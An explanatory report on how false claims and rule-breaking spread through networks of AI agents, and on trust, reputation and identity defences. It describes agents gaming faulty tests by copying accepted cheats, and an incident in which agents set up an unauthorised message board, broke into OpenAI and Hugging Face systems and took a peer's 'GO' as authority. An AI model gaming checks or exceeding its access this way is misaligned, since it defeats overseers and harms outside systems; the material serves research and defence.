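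An agent that receives a false claim may pass it on or correct it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied both outcomes in 500 chains of two or three agents. The agents answered questions on ten topics, such as DNA, the Roman Empire and black holes, and each agent received the question and everything earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into individual factual claims and scored each from 0 to 1 against the evidence, with higher scores meaning weaker support.

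In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also matched claims in each answer with those in the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept, still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or removed) | 3.8% |
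| Changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Corrections were almost five times as common as amplifications. Amplification fell from 8.9% of claims at the first handover to 5.6% at the second, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deleting a doubtful claim can improve the hallucination score even if it makes the answer less complete. Some agents also removed or spoiled true claims.

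The choice of models accounts for part of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the lower score at the end could reflect a more careful model rather than the benefit of a third reading. Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in a separate test. Chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so a later position seems to help, but by about 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the main experiment.

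Errors are also easy to stop in a chain, because each agent passes its answer directly to only one other. About 48% of the claims in the table reached the next agent unchanged, weakened or amplified. If every false claim had that chance of surviving, R would be about 0.48 in a chain. If each agent sent its answer to four others that checked it equally well, R would be about 1.9. This comparison is rough, since a weakened claim does less harm than an intact one, but it shows how the same agents could contain errors in one layout and multiply them in another.

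The task also makes the chain results weak evidence about agents that act on a colleague's output without reviewing it. The agents in the chain had to improve a text on a well-documented subject, so rereading earlier claims was part of their job, whereas C in the invoice cascade copied B's verdict before finishing its own check.

### What the models leave out

Both models keep trust fixed, but agents' trust in each other varies. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to discussions between agents and found that stubbornness and trust weights changed from one question to the next. Agents that were more confident than the others had most of the influence. This helps a group if confidence reflects knowledge, but harms it if the most confident agent is wrong.

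Trust also changes after a mistake is discovered, so with fixed weights, neither model can reproduce the spread of distrust that halted the invoice payments. Abedini and colleagues use the persuasion model to show that lowering the trust weight on a suspect agent limits its influence, but an operator has to choose that weight because the equation doesn't describe how trust changes.

The links between agents may change while a false belief spreads. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, agents could follow and unfollow one another, as they might in an open network. If agents unfollow one that keeps repeating a false claim, k falls and the claim may die out. If they instead follow a popular source, that source gains the reach of the centre of a star network. A value of R calculated from the original network would not reflect either change.

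Claims also differ in plausibility, so a single value of q can mislead. When two persuaders argued against each other in the same study, agents ended close to their model's initial view. They consistently agreed more with statements about climate and economic policy than with those about culture and social norms. An invoice agent might likewise accept that a delivery was a day late but question a claim that the supplier had doubled its prices. An operator would need to estimate q separately for different kinds of claim, and again after changing the model.

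Finally, neither model records where a claim came from. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated claims can look like independent support, and that an error stored in memory can return later as apparent confirmation. In the AI Village, the agents similarly took the empty contact file as evidence for the mistake that had produced it. In the invoice vote, E saw three approvals that all came from B's single misreading. To discover this, someone has to trace which agents checked the delivery record, because counting how many agents hold a belief can't reveal it.

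## Does rule-breaking spread between agents too?

In the invoice cascade, C copied B's verdict because it accepted B's misreading as true. An agent can also copy behaviour that its instructions forbid. Suppose the company forbids its agents to approve an invoice without a delivery record, but its accounting software checks only that the delivery-number field isn't empty. B enters an invented number and the payment goes through. C sees B's entry in a shared log and invents a number for another supplier's invoice. Giving C the correct facts wouldn't help, because C already has the rule in its instructions and made up the number itself.

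Reward hacking is when an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads, with their design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

### A programming task with a faulty test

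Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing the tests and writing code for particular test inputs. If the task was impossible, the agent was to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could abort or submit a correct program that failed one test.

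Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Software flagged suspected cheats, and language models then checked them without being told which version of the experiment each agent came from. A general formula that happened to pass every test counted as honest.

Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so honest work could almost never be labelled "accepted". About four fifths of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

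### Accepted and rejected cheats

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem. An especially tempting problem gives agents more cheats to see and also makes them more likely to cheat anyway.

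In another experiment, Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what the record contained. Cheating rose from 44% when the record contained no accepted cheats to 96% with one and 100% with three.

The 44% shows that agents didn't need a bad example to cheat. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions that says code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

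Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection, since most agents copied one even when the record labelled it "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. With only one approved cheat for comparison, this experiment can't show how much the reviewer's rejections helped.

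Cheating also carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The gap largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). The carry-over therefore seems to depend mostly on the conversation history, as inherited drift does.

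### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by acting as permission, because the system has approved something the instructions forbid. It could also supply a method, because it contains working code that passes where honest code fails. Combining results from three of Vaid's experiments helps separate these explanations.

| | No cheat in the record | Cheat in the record |
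|---|---|---|
| No sign of acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 cheated (64%) |
| Acceptance sentence, and an "accepted" label on any cheat | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) | 81 of 84 cheated (96%) |

Signs of acceptance and code to copy each raise cheating without the other, so both explanations appear to be right. Because the set-ups differed slightly, the table doesn't reliably show which effect is larger.

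The identity of the cheater made little difference, although an unlabelled cheat also shows that a teammate broke the rule, and this precedent might matter as much as the code. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. In the first experiment, anonymous cheating code raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted had no further effect.

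Precedent without code had no visible effect in a smaller study. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repair tasks with a protected test that no correct repair could pass. In 104 runs, the agents read that a peer had edited the test and that the edit had either gone unpunished or been blocked as a violation. No agent edited the test in these runs. When a forged message claimed that someone in charge had authorised the edit, agents made it in 3 of 52 runs. This fits the permission explanation, but three cases are few, and most of the runs included an explicit instruction that a peer's behaviour gives no permission.

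A peer's confession to cheating had a small average effect in a study that also used impossible programming tasks. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomly gave each of 420 teams one of three scripted colleagues. One said that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", one reported that it had left the faulty test failing, and one stayed silent. Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the confession, 55.7% after the honest report and 62.9% after silence.

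The effect may have been so much weaker than in Vaid's experiments because the colleague described its trick in a sentence without showing code, and no label marked the cheat as accepted. The averages also understate the shift in some models, because colleagues influenced only those without a settled tendency to cheat or stay honest. Agents also picked up the colleague's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the colleague confessed, compared with 3.4% after it stayed silent.

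Agents may also cheat because they see honest agents fail. In one of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Those teammates had not said cheating was allowed or shown how to do it.

### Why warnings help less after acceptance

An honest agent can reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that names the faulty test and repeats the rule. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, a message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference.

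A warning was much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat "accepted". After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat had that label and 20% if it had no label. Vaid argues that acceptance signals what the group tolerates. The warning repeats a rule the agent already has, but the label is evidence that breaking the rule works, and the honest agent cannot withdraw the label.

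Part of the difference comes from the higher starting rate of cheating. If 96% of agents cheat, the odds of cheating are 24 to 1. Vaid estimates that a warning multiplies the odds by 0.04 when the cheat isn't accepted. That multiplier would reduce odds of 24 to about 1, so roughly half the agents would still cheat. After acceptance, the estimated multiplier is 0.14, which leaves odds of about 3.4. At those odds 77% of agents would cheat, close to the 82% in the experiment. Acceptance therefore makes more agents inclined to cheat and also weakens the warning.

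### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which every agent had six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 could see their neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after the same number of rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

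The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly. Eleven per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, but only six had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Vaid confirms that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. They may have done so because they saw honest neighbours failing.

The comparison between 44% and 2% is also weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. After the first round, the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour, so conditions that encouraged one agent to cheat could have encouraged its neighbours too. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. In networks working on a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

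### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested was susceptible, as were two small open models, but the size of the effect varied. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

The ranking can change with the task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to game an automated check, then gave their code to 14 other models as examples for new problems. With one kind of trick, Claude Opus 4.7 produced reward hacks in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it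 could try again with feedback, it used a hack in roughly 15% to 25% of cases.

A low cheating rate can mean that a model won't cheat or that it doesn't know how. Vaid thinks Claude Opus 5.5's low rate is unlikely to come from a lack of ability, because the model identified the faulty test every time. But this result covers only one Anthropic model on one type of task.

Hu and colleagues also derive a version of the reproduction factor that takes honest successes into account:

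R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts a hack when one example contains it, and u is the chance that it passes the check without having seen a hack. Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. If they pass 25% of the time, R is 2 and it spreads. Honest solutions that pass the check give later agents something better to copy. Vaid's tasks produced almost no such solutions, so hacks could spread particularly easily.

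Models also differ in how well they follow rules outside programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models a purchasing job and a regulation that required them to use certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Information about whether another agent had been fined or escaped an audit was among the pressures that led to large failures.

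### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, rule-breaking spread among agents outside a designed experiment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking an internal cybersecurity test set up an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

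OpenAI reports that the agents began to influence one another's behaviour and reasoning through their messages. One agent stopped because the action it was considering would harm a real system outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although a peer had no authority to give it. Restraint could also spread. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another objected on ethical grounds and the first dropped the idea. Some agents refused to take part.

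Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Influence or selection?

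A participation rate of 90% could result from selection rather than influence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are already determined to cheat, and only those 100 search for and find a shared channel. If 90 of them cheat, the channel's participation rate is 90%, even if the messages changed nobody's behaviour. If a researcher shows the messages to 500 of the 1,000 agents, chosen at random, each half will include about 50 determined cheaters. Any clear difference in cheating between the halves then measures the messages' influence.

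There are good reasons to suspect a selection effect in the incident. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, which may also have made them easier to influence. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Agents that could do more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

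The agents also had their own reasons to join. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

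The timing is better evidence of influence. Participation among agents on the board jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough, and hundreds of agents switched from other projects. A prior inclination to cheat doesn't explain why they switched when they did. But the breakthrough gave them a new method as well as an example, so we can't tell from the jump whether they would have followed their peers without the new method.

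The experiments by Ozer and colleagues and Vaid's tests with planted records used random assignment, which separates influence from selection. They show that a peer's conduct can cause rule-breaking, but their percentages can't be applied to the incident, where the agents worked for days on much harder tasks. Estimating influence there would require comparing similar agents on the same unsolvable tasks, some with access to the board and some without. Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts only from agents that had used the board.

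## How should an agent decide whom to trust?

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent treated a peer's "GO" as authorisation. To judge a message like this, an agent needs to know who sent it, how reliable the sender has been and what evidence supports it.

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true. If agent B misreads a delivery record and signs "pay", the signature is valid even though the verdict is wrong.

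### One attacker with many names

Suppose the company lets its suppliers' agents join the invoice vote. One supplier registers eight of its own agents under different names, which gives it eight of the 15 votes, enough to approve its own invoices. Each of the eight signs its messages with a valid key. Raising the threshold to two thirds wouldn't help for long, because the supplier could register more agents.

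*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one participant uses many names and keys to pose as separate agents. The attack defeats any rule that counts agents, including the limit f in Byzantine agreement and the limit F in W-MSR. These limits are meant to apply to separate participants, but an agent on a network sees only names and keys.

An agent could test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses up a large part of a participant's resources, such as a puzzle that takes a computer a long time to solve but that the agent can check quickly. Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. Douceur also proves that if the agent doesn't test everyone at the same time, an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect any number of identities.

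Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, ten dishonest members can admit as many fakes as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, a single attacker with ordinary resources can also gain several identities. With 100 honest members, it can pass the tests of ten members under one name, then those of another ten under a second name, and so on until it has ten identities. A system that could tolerate a third of its identities being false would then tolerate only one dishonest participant in 30.

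Douceur concludes that large networks can't rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority that ties each identity to one participant. This authority can be implicit. Some systems identify members by their internet addresses, and so rely on whoever assigns the addresses, often without their designers noticing. Later researchers found few alternatives. About half of the 90 papers classified in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution.

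Whether such an authority exists depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks governed by one organisation, networks shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open networks with no central governing authority. A company that runs all seven invoice agents can issue their keys itself, and the members of a shared network can agree on who issues them. In an open network, nobody has that role. The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend depend on identity standards for agents, which they list as a gap, so as of August 2026 an operator couldn't rely much on an unknown agent's identity.

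Even a reliable identity leaves two problems specific to language-model agents. An operator can honestly register 50 copies of one agent, and the copies will make the same mistakes, so a vote should perhaps count operators or models rather than agents. An agent can also keep its name and key when its operator replaces the model behind it, so the new model inherits a reputation based on the old model's behaviour.

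### Scoring past conduct

Once an identity is stable, other agents can keep a record of its conduct. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such a record into a score:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

The score estimates the probability that the agent's next act will be good. Adding 1 and 2 has the same effect as starting every agent with one good act and one bad one, so an unknown agent scores 1/2. It also stops a single good act from producing a perfect score. After 20 good acts and no bad ones, the score is 21/22, or about 0.95.

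If the agent then behaves badly five times in a row, its score is still 21/27, or 0.78, because the 20 earlier good acts outweigh the five bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of all earlier evidence each time new evidence arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the latest act counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The 20 good acts add up to 8.8 before the bad acts and 5.2 after them. The five bad acts add up to 4.1, so the score is (5.2 + 1)/(5.2 + 4.1 + 2), or 0.55.

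| History | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 good acts | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 20 good acts, then 5 bad | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 good acts | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 good acts, then 1 bad | 0.998 | 0.83 |

Suppose other agents stop relying on an agent once its score falls below 0.7. After 20 good acts, an agent would fall below that threshold after nine bad acts if the score is calculated without forgetting, but after only three if it is calculated with forgetting.

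This faster reaction also lowers the scores of reliable agents. With a factor of 0.9, the combined weight of an agent's past acts never exceeds ten, so even a flawless agent can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. If the company required 0.95 before an agent could approve invoices alone, no agent would ever qualify. A single honest mistake also lowers the score of an agent with 1,000 good acts by about 0.08. A milder factor of 0.99 raises the maximum score to 0.99 but reacts more slowly, so an agent still scores 0.76 after 20 good acts followed by five bad ones.

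To use the formula, someone also has to decide which acts were good. For an invoice, that may be clear only weeks later, when the warehouse checks its stock. If the other agents rate B on whether its verdict matched theirs, B earns a high score by agreeing with the majority, and an agent that correctly disagrees loses points.

### Trust by recommendation

In a large network, an agent will have dealt with few of the others, so it has to rely on their opinions of one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a method for doing this, designed for file-sharing networks where some members answered requests with fake or infected files.

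Each member counts its good downloads from every other member and subtracts the bad ones, treating negative results as zero. It then divides each result by the total, so the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This prevents a member from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. However, because negative results are treated as zero, a member with a terrible record gets the same score as a stranger.

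EigenTrust then combines these opinions and gives more weight to the opinions of trusted members:

tᵢ = (1 − a) Σ cⱼᵢtⱼ + apᵢ

Here tᵢ is the network's overall trust in member i, and cⱼᵢ is the share of member j's trust that goes to i. The designers name a few members to trust from the start, and pᵢ is member i's share of this initial trust. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the result depends on the designers' choice. Because trust in each member depends on trust in the others, the network recalculates the values until they stop changing. In a simulation with 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

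For example, suppose the designers trust P from the start. P trusts only Q. Q gives 80% of its trust to P and 20% to X, which once sent it a good file. X and Y trust only each other. If a = 0, trust that reaches X never returns to P or Q, so X and Y eventually hold all of it. If a = 0.2, they end up with 26%, and if a = 0.5, with 6%. Increasing a limits what X and Y can gain by praising each other, but makes the network more dependent on P.

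In simulations where 40% of the members formed a hostile group that sent only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake when members chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were fake, some of them because of honest members' mistakes. The simulations assumed that the network calculated the trust scores correctly and that none of the initially trusted members was hostile. Kamvar and colleagues call those members essential because without them a hostile group could greatly raise its own scores.

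The simulations also showed that trust can become concentrated in one member. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted source available, that source gained even more trust and eventually served almost every request it could answer. All the members were honest, and a different one became the favourite in each run, so the outcome was a matter of luck. Choosing sources at random, with higher odds for more trusted ones, spread the work much more evenly and kept out fake files just as well. In the invoice cascade, C, D and E could likewise have avoided depending on B alone by consulting several agents with good records.

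### DigiNotar, a trusted source that failed

Web browsers also rely on recommendations. A certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a key belongs to, say, google.com. The browser accepts the certificate because the authority is on its trusted list. In the summer of 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in its name.

In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, Prins (2011) counted 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA. Anyone who held one and could intercept a user's connection could pose as the real website. In August, DigiNotar received requests from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, to check whether the false Google certificate was valid. The European Union cybersecurity agency ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*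 cautions that this number is only an indication of how many people the attackers spied on, because some browsers never send these requests and attackers can block or fake them.

DigiNotar discovered 128 false certificates on 19 July and cancelled them, then found and cancelled about 200 more by the end of the month. But it had no record of the Google certificate that the attackers were using in Iran, and that certificate stayed valid until 29 August. Nobody could tell how many other unrecorded certificates existed. According to ENISA, the only remedy left was to remove DigiNotar from the browsers' lists.

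That step also invalidated the genuine certificates. The Dutch websites that had bought them still had secure keys, but browsers no longer had a basis for accepting the certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that the disruption reached government services. DigiNotar went bankrupt. Browsers had accepted false identities while they trusted DigiNotar, then rejected real ones after they stopped. A network of agents that depends on one issuer of identities, or on one initially trusted member like P, faces both risks.

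A larger source can do more damage, because the more agents depend on it, the more reluctant everyone will be to stop trusting it. ENISA notes that Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack that March, and that authorities of this size may be too large to remove.

Browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, any of which could vouch for any website. The long list made browsers less secure because an attacker only had to break into the weakest authority. Agents could avoid this problem by requiring a quorum. If every agent had credentials from three authorities and other agents required any two of them, one compromised authority couldn't create a false identity, and removing it wouldn't invalidate the real ones.

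However, the authorities would have to be truly independent. DigiNotar ran at least 30 of them under different names, some for outside bodies such as the Dutch bar association. Prins found that a single user name and a weak password gave access to the servers for all of them. A good record had not been a reliable guide either, since an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year.

### How agents game a reputation

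Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Agents can earn good ratings in the same two ways, and they can escape a bad record by changing their names.

An agent can earn trust through good conduct and then betray it, because relying on a score means assuming that the agent will go on behaving as it has so far. Forgetting old ratings helps only after the betrayal. To make trust harder to earn this way, a network can weight each rating by the value of the transaction. If a $1,000 sale counts as one good act, 20 honest sales of $100 count as two, and the seller's score is 0.75 instead of 0.95. The seller then needs a history of large honest sales before anyone trusts it with another large one.

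No score can prevent a first betrayal, though, and rare ones may never lower it much. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a member that sends one infected file in every 100. Without a forgetting factor, such a member's beta score would approach 0.99. If one bad act could be ruinous, as with a very large payment, the company should require a second approval whatever the agent's score.

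An agent benefits from changing its name whenever a newcomer's score is higher than its own. In the earlier example with a forgetting factor of 0.9, this happens after the sixth bad act, when the agent's score falls just below 0.5. EigenTrust removes this incentive by giving newcomers no trust. But honest newcomers then can't build a record, so Kamvar and colleagues reserve a 10% chance of picking a member with zero trust whenever someone chooses a source. An attacker with thousands of new names can take up most of that 10%, so honest newcomers will hardly ever be chosen.

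The usual way to stop an attacker from creating many names is to make each new name harder to get. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a puzzle that people can solve and computers can't, such as reading distorted text. That can't work among AI agents, because the honest members are computers too. The network could instead ask for a deposit, which an agent would lose if others caught it cheating. A rich attacker could still buy many names, but would have to pay for each one.

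Weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation removes most of the benefit of mutual praise. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, praise from an agent with no record has no effect. EigenTrust goes further. A group whose members trust only one another gains nothing unless at least one of them receives trust from outside the group, as X did from Q.

Attackers can respond by dividing the work. In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, some hostile members sent only good files and used the trust they earned to recommend others that sent fakes. The group had to supply about 400 good files to get 5,000 fakes accepted, compared with more than 1,000 when every hostile member sent a mix of good files and fakes. This works because EigenTrust assumes that members that share good files also give honest opinions. A network can avoid this assumption by scoring recommendations separately, so that an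 agent's recommendations lose influence if it vouches for a cheat.

### Setting trust weights from known answers

Operators can test agents directly instead of relying on agents' opinions of one another. Abedini and colleagues built such a defence on the Friedkin–Johnsen model of persuasion, in which a trust weight sets how much one agent's belief moves another's.

In the earlier example with seven agents, B never moved from its false belief of 1. The other six had a prior of 0 with a weight of 0.2, gave B 1/6 of their trust and settled at 0.4. Suppose they cut B's share to 1/30 and divide the other 29/30 equally among the remaining five. Their belief then settles where

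x = 0.8 × (1/30 + 29x/30)

which gives x ≈ 0.12. The six could reach the same result without singling out B, but only by raising the weight on their priors from 0.2 to about 0.56. They would then be much less open to one another's corrections as well. Cutting one agent's weight is more precise, provided that they cut the right one. If B is the only agent that has read the delivery record properly, the same change moves the others from 0.4 to 0.12 on a true claim.

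Abedini and colleagues gave the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers to find out whose weight to cut. Each agent's weight was its accuracy squared, so 80% correct gave a weight of 0.64. If B got four of the ten right and the other agents got all of them, B's weight would be 0.16 against 1 for each of the others, close to the 1/30 in the example. The system's owner assigned the weights, and the agents couldn't change them. This is safer than relying on each agent's stated confidence, which an attacker can exaggerate.

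A second version of the defence had no warm-up. All agents started with a weight of 0.5, and the owner adjusted the weights after checking a random 20% of the real questions. A third version combined the warm-up with random checks. The researchers also tested an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly. The table shows the share of honest agents' answers that the attacker turned from right to wrong.

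| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker prepared for it | Warm-up and random checks, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up helped every model against an unprepared attacker, and random checks helped all but MiniMax-M2.5. When the attacker gamed the warm-up, the defence did great harm. The attacker misled GPT-OSS-120B in 95% of cases, although that model had resisted best without the defence. This was probably because the researchers put the trust weights into the agents' prompts and told them to follow the most trusted agents rather than a simple majority. An attacker with a perfect warm-up score had a weight of 1, while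 an honest agent with 80% accuracy had 0.64.

Adding random checks repaired much of this damage, but for three of the five models, the prepared attacker still did more harm than an attacker facing no defence. Abedini and colleagues describe the prepared attacker as a worst case, since a real attacker wouldn't normally know which questions belong to the warm-up. The defence therefore depends partly on keeping those questions secret. The company could mix old invoices that have verified verdicts into the agents' daily work, but this would only work if the agents couldn't tell them from new ones.

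Random checks can also miss hostile behaviour. If the owner checks one question in five at random, an agent that turns hostile can mislead the others on four questions, on average, before its first check. Each failed check then only partly reduces its weight. The checks cover only an agent's first answer, given before it has heard from the others, so an attacker could answer correctly at first, keep its high weight and then argue for a wrong answer. The experiment didn't test this, because its attackers defended the wrong answer from the start.

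The method also needs an owner who knows some of the right answers and whom every agent accepts. A company can be that owner for its own agents, but an open network has no such owner. Abedini and colleagues leave networks without an owner to future work.

### Believing a liar and ignoring a witness

Agents can trust too much or too little. Anthropic's August 2026 tests covered both errors. One test included a scout that lied, and in the other, each decisive fact was known to only one agent.

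Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averaged all the reports and one that excluded a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the better strategy. The weaker models had enough evidence to identify the liar but didn't fully use it.

In the hidden-fact test, groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually settled on the worse option, which the shared facts favoured. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, where members with unshared facts either never mention them or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. Changing how much agents trust each other therefore addresses only part of the problem, because it can't help if the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it.

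One general level of suspicion can't prevent both errors, because more suspicion protects an agent from a lying scout but makes it more likely to dismiss a colleague who alone knows the truth. In the persuasion model with equal trust weights, any setting that protects the six agents when B is wrong also makes them ignore B when B is right. If agents in B's position are right half the time, every setting gives the wrong result in half the cases. General suspicion does harm even when nobody lies. Berdoz and colleagues found that a warning about Byzantine agents made honest groups agree less often.

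People avoid this trade-off by trusting only under certain conditions. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Such institutions work by changing people's incentives so that others can catch and correct misplaced trust, not by making anyone a better judge of truth. AI agents mostly lack equivalent institutions, since they often have no reputation to lose and meet no one who remembers them.

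The most useful condition for agents is whether they can check the claim. If D alone says the goods never arrived, the other six can ask for the delivery record and read it themselves instead of deciding how far to trust D. The record then matters more than D's score or the number of agents who disagree with D. If nobody can check the record, the agents should consider D's past accuracy on delivery records, not on arithmetic. If D has no such history either, it makes sense to hold the invoice and ask a person.

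Agents may not follow this procedure unless someone builds it in. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but the models tended not to act on this without prompting. The company running the agents can put part of the procedure into ordinary code. Its program could reject any "pay" verdict that doesn't cite a delivery number, and check each number against the warehouse's own records. An invented number would then fail even if the other agents trusted the agent that entered it.

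## How can a spreading failure be contained and repaired?

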